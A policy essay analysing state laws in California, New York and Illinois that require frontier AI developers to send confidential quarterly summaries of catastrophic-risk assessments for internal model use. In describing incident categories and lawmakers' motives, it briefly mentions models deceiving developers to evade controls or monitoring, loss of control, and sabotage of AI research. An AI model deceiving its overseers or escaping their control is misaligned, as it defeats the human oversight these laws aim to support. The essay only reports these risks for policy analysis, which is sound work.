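# Confidential periodic reports of AI catastrophic-risk assessments to state emergency agencies: the case for and against

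## What the reports are and why governments want them

In an internal-use summary, an AI developer confidentially tells a government agency what it has concluded about the risk that its own use of its most powerful models could contribute to a catastrophe. California has required the largest developers to send these summaries to its Office of Emergency Services since January 2026, by default every three months. New York and Illinois have enacted similar requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states, a public-records exemption lets the agency refuse requests for copies.

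### Frontier models and internal use

The duty first appeared in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires the internal-use summary only from large frontier developers. A frontier developer is any company that trains, or begins to train, a frontier model. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A foundation model is an AI model with broad training data and general-purpose output that people can adapt to many different tasks.

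The statute defines "deploy" (roughly, to give a model to a third party for use) but does not define internal use. The term ordinarily covers a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that have to write these reports, also includes in-house versions of released models that have stronger abilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than the public versions.

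AI companies usually keep a new model in-house for some time before releasing it. Staff test it, look for dangerous abilities and produce improved versions, and they can also use it for the company's own coding and research. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Delaney and colleagues expect some developers to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could then use them too.

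Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's public account of the model's abilities and safety tests, this worried staff enough that they held a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use, which Anthropic had never done before. They wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. The model passed, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's acknowledgement that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review, during monitored internal use. When Anthropic announced the model, it gave access only to a limited set of partners,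 for defensive security work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

### Why lawmakers ask about internal use

A model used inside the company may have access that no customer's copy would have. Delaney and colleagues list training infrastructure, safety-testing pipelines, security controls, private code and the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model and that anyone could copy to obtain it. The model also gets little outside scrutiny at this stage, because much of the independent testing and public criticism comes with a product launch.

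The reports distinguish the risk that a model takes harmful actions on its own initiative from the risk that an employee or contractor with privileged access misuses it. Either could lead to sabotage of the company's AI research, a biological or cyber attack, or an unauthorised copy of the weights.

California's legislators knew of this gap when they wrote the duty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, explained that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, while the bill's public reports cover only released models. The analysis drew on an expert working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened after vetoing an earlier, stricter bill. The group's premise was that AI companies know the most about their models' capabilities and risks. It compared their position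 with that of the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it.

Some developers already published safety information voluntarily. The California Legislature found that not all did so consistently or in enough detail, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said its requirements formalised practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed.

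### From assessment to summary

In a risk assessment, a developer decides how dangerous a model is. The assessment starts from the developer's own written framework, which the state laws require large frontier developers to publish. The framework sets out the dangers the developer tests for and the level of capability that would cause alarm. Anthropic's framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. It also defines tiers of capability for judging a model against these dangers.

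Staff and outside testers then examine the model. The biological tests of Mythos Preview included attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, and a trial in which people worked on a virology protocol with Mythos Preview, an older model or no model. Other tests measured how well it could do the work of the company's own researchers and whether it could evade safeguards. Finally, the developer weighs the results against the protections in place and judges the remaining risk.

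Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low, and the detail behind that word varied from one danger to another:

- For known types of chemical and biological weapon, it judged the risk very low but not negligible, given its safeguards.
- For novel weapons of those kinds, it judged that the risk would be low even after a general release, with substantial uncertainty.
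- It rated the risk from a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, as very low but higher than for earlier models.
- On automated research, it found that the model did not cross the company's threshold, which is the compression of two years of AI progress into one. It held this conclusion with less confidence than for any previous model.

Those verdicts take up about one page of a roughly 245-page document, so a summary can leave out most of an assessment. California's statute calls for "a summary of any assessment" but prescribes no length or contents. A summary could therefore be a single sentence saying that risks remain low, or it could give each verdict with its caveat, or also describe the tests. A reader who has only the summary learns the developer's judgement but needs the underlying tests to check it. Delaney and colleagues want developers to submit something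 closer to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and what counts as an incident

Catastrophic risk has a precise meaning in these laws. The California Legislature defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute materially to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident a frontier model must do at least one of these things:

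- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as lost property. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds, routes and exclusions, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical to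 the other two.

Because the harm must come from a single incident, a model that helped with thousands of small, unconnected thefts would not meet the definition even if the losses passed $1 billion. A model's escape from its developer's control is not in itself a catastrophe, so the developer has to judge whether such an escape could foreseeably contribute to harm on the scale the law describes. The same test applies to sabotage of the developer's research.

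A critical safety incident, by contrast, is something that has already happened. All three states list four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

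Only deception by the model can qualify as a critical safety incident before anyone has been harmed. If someone stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not qualify. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed some categories to events that cause actual harm as one of several changes to meet opponents' concerns.

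### Three channels

Information about catastrophic risk can therefore leave a company by three legal routes. The table gives the deadlines in California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois deadlines come from a draft of the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the signed law.

| Channel | What makes it due | Deadline | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | Anyone |
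| Event-triggered report | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | The receiving agency, and in Illinois also the attorney general |
| Periodic submission (the internal-use summary) | The calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Officials with authority or a specific need to know |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

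A developer's public report on a model is due when it deploys the model, which for Mythos Preview could not have been before the partners received access. An event-triggered report is due only after one of the four incidents. In the six weeks before the partners had access, a state could routinely have learned about the model only from the periodic submission.

### What an emergency agency ordinarily does

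The California agency that receives the summaries spends most of its effort on other hazards. According to the state budget's *Office of Emergency Services*, its task is to protect lives and property by preparing for disasters, responding to them and helping communities recover. It coordinates mutual aid, in which a local government facing a fire or flood uses its own resources first and then asks its neighbours for help. During an emergency, its officials act as the governor's immediate staff. The agency also oversees the state's 9-1-1 system and channels federal disaster money. In 2025–26 it had some 1,900 positions and a budget of about $4.4 billion, of which $3.9 billion was for the programme that manages grants.

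Some of Cal OES's work is more closely related to AI. It runs the state's homeland security strategy, including a centre that gathers and shares intelligence on threats, and oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES receives both incident reports and internal-use summaries through a secure online portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought law enforcement was better equipped to respond quickly to urgent incidents, which is why a separate 24-hour rule covers them.

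A government that wants these reports must decide who receives them, what they contain, how often they come, and how secret they are. Illinois and California chose their emergency agencies as recipients, while New York chose an office inside its financial regulator. The required contents matter because a developer can reduce the same assessment to one sentence or spread it over hundreds of pages. Frequency matters because models can move quickly from internal use to release. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to public announcement in less than half of a three-month interval. On secrecy, an earlier version of California's bill would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments, and legislators made them confidential only in the last weeks before the bill became law.

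## California: quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services

### From publication to confidential summary

California's duty to report on internal use began as a duty to publish. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes a version of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) that would have required each large developer to post on its website any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer would choose the timetable but would have to state the interval in days in a public safety protocol. The staff expected publication to help experts and the public, as well as officials, understand the risks and prepare for them.

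Amendments on 5 September replaced publication with confidential summaries for Cal OES, leaving little time to debate the change. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the new text on 11 September, its staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill 45–7 the next day, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

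The same amendments removed several provisions that would have helped outsiders to check a developer's account of its internal models.

| | July 2025 text, with the committee's amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer discloses | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary of any such assessment |
| Who may read it | Anyone | Personnel with a specific need to know |
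| Timetable | The developer's choice, in a public document | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sends to Cal OES |
| Omissions | The developer explains redactions as far as security allows, and keeps the full text for five years | No rule for the summaries |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| A model crosses one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Report to the attorney general within 15 days | No separate report |
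| Highest penalty | $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that create a danger | $1 million per violation |

The September text added a default interval, whereas the July text would have let a developer publish once a year or less often. But the same set of amendments removed publication of the assessments and their future audits. In July the committee's staff had argued for audits by comparing self-assessment to students grading their own exams, and that comparison applies even more strongly to a document that only a few officials will see.

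The bill's sponsors wrote their July letter before anyone proposed a quarterly confidential filing, so they did not defend one. The Secure AI Project, one of three sponsoring organisations, argued for publication. It wrote that companies were warning of serious risks from their own systems, but no law required them to tell the public how they managed those risks. It added that the bill's rules on internal use followed recommendations from the governor's working group. The working group feared that a sufficiently capable system might deceive its developer and evade oversight, so it wanted oversight to cover internal testing as well as released products.

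Anthropic wrote in support of the September text and listed the confidential summaries among the bill's requirements. It argued that without a law, competition would give AI companies growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This is a good argument for some kind of legal duty, but a weaker one for confidential summaries, because neither rivals nor customers can see whether a company's summary is thorough.

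Industry opponents objected to both versions. In July a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said publishing detailed security practices was almost like a bank posting the positions of its cameras and the routines of its guards. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, said detailed public reports would expose weaknesses to attackers and deprive developers of their competitive edge. After the change to confidential summaries, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called the three-month interval unnecessary. They also warned that Cal OES would have to keep the summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries.

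The letter, as the committee printed it, gives no reason why reporting every three months is too often. The security objection is more serious, since a single state office would hold several rival companies' accounts of their most dangerous models. But to support it, the opponents cited a passage in which the working group advised caution about disclosing specific vulnerabilities before anyone had fixed them, and a confidential summary need not describe any.

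### What a developer has to send

The core of the duty is one sentence in section 22757.12(d) of the Business and Professions Code, which requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use but does not require the developer to carry one out.

The California Legislature dealt with this indirectly, through the safety framework that each large developer must publish. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. A developer that breaks its own framework can be penalised, so one that commits to an internal-use assessment every quarter must do it. A developer that commits only to an assessment "where appropriate" could go a long time without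 producing anything to summarise. SB 53 leaves unclear whether a developer with nothing new to report must file a statement saying so.

Oddly, the section doesn't specify what the confidential summary must contain, though it does for the public report that a large developer posts on its website with a new model. The public report must summarise the risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the developer took under its framework. The confidential summary can therefore lawfully contain less information than the public report.

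The rules on redaction have a similar gap because they apply only to published documents. When a developer removes sensitive material from a document it publishes, it must describe and justify the removal as far as security permits, and keep the full version for five years. But a developer can leave a finding out of its confidential summary without marking the omission, and SB 53 does not require it to keep the underlying assessment.

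The developer also largely controls the timetable. It can replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by informing Cal OES in writing, without the agency's approval, and the law sets no maximum interval. A developer might argue that a yearly summary is reasonable because SB 53 requires it to review its framework only once a year. A court might reject that argument, given the three-month default, but it would consider the question only if the attorney general sued.

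SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. A contract that forbade the developer to discuss a particular model with anyone else could therefore keep that model out of the summary.

### What Cal OES can do with a summary

Cal OES has two express duties. It must set up a confidential channel for the summaries, and it must restrict access to personnel with a specific need to know and guard against unauthorised access.

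California's constitution requires legislators to justify limits on public access, such as the summaries' exemption from public-records requests. The Legislature found that the summaries may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The exemption applies only to requests to the government, and SB 53 does not stop a developer from publishing its own summary.

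Incident reports get more attention under the same law. Cal OES must review every incident report that developers file. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass these reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor would see the incident reports that the public cannot, possibly with trade secrets removed. None of the provisions on incident reports mentions internal-use summaries, and legislators have no equivalent express way to see them.

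The difference also appears in the cost estimates. *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis for the Assembly floor vote, projected that Cal OES would need money to "receive" summaries and to "review" incident reports.

The agency's general role closes some of these gaps. Cal OES hardly needs express permission to read summaries that the law requires companies to send it, and it can assign staff to do so. But SB 53 does not require the agency to read them, so it would not breach the act if nobody opened one.

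Whether Cal OES may share a summary is less clear. The agency ordinarily shares information. Its cybersecurity centre coordinates information sharing for the state, and according to state budget documents, its threat assessment system exchanges intelligence with local, federal and tribal agencies and private partners. The need-to-know rule refers to "personnel" without limiting the word to Cal OES's own employees, so officials could argue that it covers a federal weapons expert whose advice they need. But legislators left the summaries off the list of the kinds of report that officials may pass on and wrote a specific limit on access to them, and courts usually let a specific rule prevail over a general one. The case for sharing is strongest when the recipient is the attorney general, who alone can sue over a false summary but does not automatically receive the summaries.

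The most serious gap in SB 53 is that it gives Cal OES no power to demand the underlying assessment, question the staff who wrote it or prescribe a template. The act lets Cal OES make regulations only to designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers may follow instead of California's. SB 53 preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so the state keeps any wider investigative power it already has. The attorney general could also obtain documents in court after filing a lawsuit, but that requires a suspicion strong enough to justify suing, and a reader who has only a short summary may never form one.

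### The portal and its readers

Developers file with Cal OES through a portal that members of the public can also use to report incidents. The web page that links to the portal quotes the statutory sentence that creates the duty to file, but gives no guidance on the length, format or contents of the summaries.

The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the hub of the state government's cybersecurity work. The centre is a sensible place to send a warning that a model can break into computer systems or that someone might steal its weights. But a summary may also cover biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control, and expertise in network security is of limited help with those.

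The portal page does not name any company that has filed a summary, give any company's schedule or state how many people read the filings. SB 53 does not require anyone to publish those facts. Under the July text, the public could have read each developer's timetable in its safety protocol and noticed a missed date. A records request might still recover some of this information, because the exemption covers "a report of assessments", and a letter that merely proposes a company's schedule is arguably not one.

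The Assembly floor analysis estimated that SB 53 would cost Cal OES in the low millions of dollars a year on a continuing basis, depending on how many people it needed. That figure covered the incident reports, the yearly report and any regulations as well as the summaries. The state Department of Justice gave a more detailed estimate, which appears to date from an earlier version of the bill that would have had developers report incidents to the attorney general. The department wanted eight posts, for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, at about $2 million a year. It warned that it could not do the work without new money, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

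The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), for a March hearing, lists nine divisions at Cal OES. None is specifically for AI, although the homeland security division could include a small AI team. The governor's budget requested $717,000 for two Cal OES posts for AI work in 2026–27, but these were for a law other than SB 53, which requires the cybersecurity centre to write a guide to sharing information about AI threats between departments (Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). The state's Office of Information Security, which was to help with the guide, said it did not have enough staff to do that and also monitor the changing risk from AI. The comment was not about SB 53, but it suggests that California had few people to spare for reading such summaries.

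### Models below the threshold

The summaries cover only frontier models, which are defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models it released that year fell below that threshold. Some of those models advanced the frontier of what AI could do.

How much of the duty this removes depends partly on how training computation is counted. Under the California Legislature's definition, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model counts as a frontier model. If the developer instead trains two separate models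 with 9 × 10^25 operations each, neither counts, although together they used far more computing. The definition does not mention the computing a developer uses for experiments or for running one model to produce training data for another. If Anthropic used the statute's counting method, most of its 2026 releases fall outside the definition.

Anthropic would still be covered by SB 53. One model above the threshold is enough to make its maker a frontier developer, and "most" implies that some Claude models were above it. But the duty to send summaries depends on the model as well as the company, so a developer with one older model above the threshold and a newer, more capable one below it only has to summarise its assessments of the older model. A company that has never begun training a model above the threshold has no duty to send summaries. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, so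 they have the same problem.

The loss may be smaller for internal use than these figures suggest, because Anthropic's statement concerned its released models, and a company's unreleased models may be larger. Developers can also voluntarily include smaller models in their summaries, though SB 53 encourages voluntary reporting below the threshold for critical safety incidents and not for the summaries.

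The whistleblower provisions avoid part of the problem because they define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models of any size. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore warn the attorney general about a dangerous model that the company may lawfully leave out of its summaries.

The California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents of the bill had predicted this difficulty in July 2025, arguing that training computation was a poor proxy for danger and could quickly become obsolete. The working group partly agreed, recommending that such thresholds be used, if at all, as an easily applied first filter. An early draft of the bill included a finding that 10^26 operations captured the current frontier, but the enacted law omits it.

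The July text would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the enacted law, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes to legislators. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that the department might propose criteria based on what models can do. The department must also consider whether outsiders can check which models a definition covers. Computing power is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic said that public estimates of the computing power behind its models had usually been too high, so an outsider relying on them could have thought that the law covered models it did not.

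### Whether the threat of a penalty keeps summaries honest

California law prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. The ban applies to private statements as well as public ones, so it covers the confidential summaries. Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

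Supporters of a recurring duty have a good argument that it keeps companies from staying silent about unreleased models. A company that chooses when to speak can avoid lying about such a model by not mentioning it. Under a fixed schedule, someone has to write a statement about the company's internal models every three months, and that person has a reason to ask the testing staff what they found and whether last quarter's answer still holds. Four false summaries in a year could count as four violations. The summaries also leave a dated record, so after an accident investigators could compare what the company told the state with what its staff knew at the time.

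In July 2025 industry groups asked California legislators to punish false statements only if they were intentional, or at least reckless. The Legislature instead exempted statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company is therefore still liable for a false statement that it sincerely believed but had no reasonable grounds to believe.

Insiders are the most likely to notice a false summary. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and share the reports it receives with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors who had read a warning that contradicted the summary would find it hard to claim good faith. But a company does not have to show its safety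 staff the summary it files, and the September amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, so outside testers lack the same protection.

The main weakness is that a vague summary is hard to prove false. If a developer wrote only that catastrophic risk from internal use "remains low", the attorney general would have to show that this judgement was materially false or misleading, and the developer could reply that it held the view honestly and on reasonable grounds. By contrast, one gap in the logs would disprove a claim that the developer had monitored every internal use of the model during the quarter.

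The ban on misleading statements helps a little, because a summary that reported low risk but omitted a serious failure of the company's safeguards could mislead even if the overall judgement was defensible. But the company could answer that no rule required it to mention the failure.

The threat of a penalty may even make the summaries worse. Each checkable fact that a developer includes could turn out to be false, while a summary that gives only a conclusion carries almost no legal risk and appears to satisfy the duty. The maximum penalty is also small, at less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer that the duty covers. The July text had a higher maximum, but only for repeat offenders. The enacted law is stricter on knowing falsehoods that endanger nobody, for which the July text would have capped the penalty at $100,000.

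Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) credits the law with holding developers to their own commitments, but argues that transparency alone is not enough. Those commitments could supply some of the precision that the summary requirement lacks. If a developer's published framework promised that each summary would list the tests, their results and any failures of monitoring, omitting them would violate the framework and expose the company to a penalty. No developer has to make that promise, but legislators could require the confidential summary to include the same four items already required in the public report.

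## New York and Illinois: who should receive the reports

Legislators in New York and Illinois reused most of California's sentence about internal-use summaries but chose different recipients. In New York, the summaries go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers. In Illinois, they go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS), which runs the scheme in consultation with the attorney general. The table compares the final text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) with the enacted text of Illinois's SB 315.

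| | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Default interval | Three months | Three months |
| Who may change it | The developer asks and the office must agree | The developer specifies a schedule, and the agency probably has to agree |
| Who may read the summaries | Personnel "authorized to know" | Personnel with "a specific need to know" |
| Sharing with other government bodies | At the office's discretion | Express power for incident reports only |
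| General power to write rules | Yes | None in the act |
| Who pays for the work | Large frontier developers, pro rata | Large frontier developers, pro rata |
| Highest penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same |
| Outside audit | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Summaries start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

In both states the penalties cover a missing summary as well as a false one, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

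### New York's financial regulator

An earlier version of New York's act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, would have had developers send redacted safety protocols to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the DFS office replaced the attorney general when negotiators aligned the act with California's law. That alignment doesn't explain the choice of a financial regulator, since California uses an emergency agency.

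New York's rule on the reporting schedule is stricter than California's, which only requires a developer to notify Cal OES of a different interval. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a different schedule must be "requested by the large frontier developer" and "agreed upon by the office". If DFS refuses, the developer must keep filing every three months.

DFS, unlike Cal OES, can also adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act, and it may consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could therefore prescribe a form for the summaries, or perhaps require developers to attach the underlying assessment. A developer might object that legislators asked only for a summary, but the clause on additional reporting is a good answer to that objection. The penalty for failing to send a "compliant document" would help DFS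 enforce such a rule.

New York's text lets DFS send summaries to other governmental entities and doesn't limit these to New York's own agencies, whereas California's text leaves open whether such sharing is allowed. DFS could therefore ask a federal weapons laboratory about a worrying biological finding. It must also consider sending summaries to the attorney general.

The public-records exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It covers reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but section 1421 deals with the documents that developers publish, and the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption to the summaries anyway, because otherwise that part of it would protect almost nothing. But anyone requesting a copy could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, and legislators could rule out that argument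 by correcting the section number.

A more serious limit is that the RAISE Act applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Released models will almost always meet that test, but an unreleased model that a company trains and uses only in California might not, and covering unreleased models is a large part of the summaries' purpose. The act would probably cover such a model if staff in a New York office used it. Illinois has a similar geographical condition for its registration requirement but none for its summaries.

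### Illinois's emergency agency

Published accounts disagree about when Illinois's duties begin. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Dougherty (2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2028. *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), an overview by the technology vendor Carahsoft, also dates the first quarterly summaries to 2028.

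The statute contradicts both. Its general effective date is 1 January 2027, and the subsections on the published framework and the audit give a later date, 1 January 2028. The subsection on internal-use summaries has no later date, so that duty begins in 2027. If the three months run from the effective date, the first summaries in both New York and Illinois will be due around the start of April.

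For the first year, Illinois will require summaries from developers but will not yet require them to have a framework. A developer could argue that it has no assessments to summarise until 2028. That argument would be hard to sustain, because California already requires a framework and New York will from January.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the text on 11 May. The Senate passed an amended version 52–5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the amendments reflected requests and recommendations from IEMA-OHS, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. The article lists the main changes but does not attribute any of them to IEMA-OHS in particular.

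A comparison of the bill's text before and after the amendments narrows the possibilities. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May would have let a developer set its own schedule, as in California. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 19 May made several changes that would suit an agency preparing for unfamiliar work:

- It added the words "and agreed upon by the Agency" to the sentence on the schedule.
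- It required developers to register with the agency every year, name contacts for its inquiries and pay its costs.
- It let the agency recognise equivalent federal rules by listing them on its website, where the earlier text called for formal rules.
- It moved the agency's first annual report from 2028 to 2029.

The fees and the lighter procedure are the likeliest to have come from IEMA-OHS, but that is a guess from who benefits.

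The added words on the schedule are less clear than New York's. The developer may use another schedule that it has specified and communicated in writing "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". A developer could argue that the agency must agree only to the updates. The better reading is that the agency must also agree to the schedule, since it would have little reason to approve updates to a schedule it cannot refuse.

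Illinois did not adopt New York's clause on sharing. Like California's law, its law expressly authorizes sharing incident reports but not summaries. The attorney general's access to the summaries is also unclear. Developers send them only to IEMA-OHS, but the confidentiality rule requires both IEMA-OHS and the attorney general to restrict access to them, which suggests that legislators expected both to hold copies. The records exemption does refer to the correct subsection.

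### What an outside audit adds

From 2028 each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent. (Dougherty reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies, but the final text contains none.)

The audit covers all of section 10 of the act, including the duty to send summaries and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, so the auditor could compare a summary with the underlying assessment and see whether the developer had left out a failed test. The auditor must also describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls.

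A company that expects this comparison has a reason to write its summaries more carefully. But an auditor might not look at a January summary until the following winter, when the company may already have replaced the model.

The agency may also not learn everything the auditor does. The 11 May text would have given the agency and the attorney general, on request, the audit report with only the redactions that federal law required. The enacted text also lets the developer redact trade secrets and anything that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, so the attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit.

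TechNet, an association of technology executives, opposed the audit. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a Senate committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails. A week earlier, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, had complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. The 19 May amendment addressed this by requiring auditors to have technical expertise and no financial ties to the developer. Curran later became a co-sponsor, but TechNet maintained its objection.

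TechNet is right that the standards are missing. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no generally accepted standard exists for deciding whether a company has controlled the risk of a model evading oversight. Two competent auditors could disagree about that, but they are much less likely to disagree about whether a company sent four summaries, or whether a summary reported the same result as the assessment. TechNet's objection is therefore weak when applied to the part of the audit that covers the summaries.

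Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audit an expensive burden on start-ups with few or no lawyers. The requirement applies only to large frontier developers, though Kudon expects more companies to cross the revenue threshold as the industry grows.

Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, criticised the audit because it checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework, and a company could follow a weak framework perfectly while its model remained dangerous. For the same reason, an accurate summary of a poor assessment would pass the audit.

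### Emergency planners or financial supervisors

The case for an emergency agency is that it can act on a warning. Wisor told Illinois legislators that three leading AI companies had reported, in their own evaluations, that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Emergency planners could respond to such a finding by reviewing hospital plans or running an exercise with public health officials. They also routinely handle sensitive information about threats. The Illinois agency has some technical background. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2322* (2025), a separate bill that stalled, would have added nuclear and radiation safety and homeland security to the responsibilities in the agency's governing act.

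But planners can do little with a summary of risk from internal use. They can work out which streets to evacuate around a chemical plant because they know its address and inventory. If a developer reports that its model could help an expert make a pathogen, planners still don't know where or when anyone might use it. And if the summary is vague, the Illinois act gives the agency no express power to demand a better one.

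Financial supervisors deal with that problem every quarter. They read confidential reports from companies that would rather disclose less, compare them with last quarter's and with competitors' reports, and ask about any changes. Staff used to doing this might notice that a developer had stopped reporting a test.

The analogy with banking is limited because a bank's capital can be expressed as a ratio with a legal minimum, while no comparable number exists for the risk that a model deceives its overseers. The RAISE Act also does not extend DFS's bank-examination powers to AI companies. DFS has no role in emergencies and no obvious expertise in AI. Both states require a developer to name three contacts, the first of whom must receive the government's inquiries, but neither act expressly requires anyone to answer those inquiries.

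Expertise depends partly on money, and both states improved on California, where the work relies on the state budget. New York and Illinois charge the cost of administration to the large frontier developers, so either office could hire specialists without taking money from fire or flood response. The acts do not specify whether the companies pay equal shares or shares based on size. An office inside a bank regulator or a disaster agency may still struggle to recruit people whom AI companies also want.

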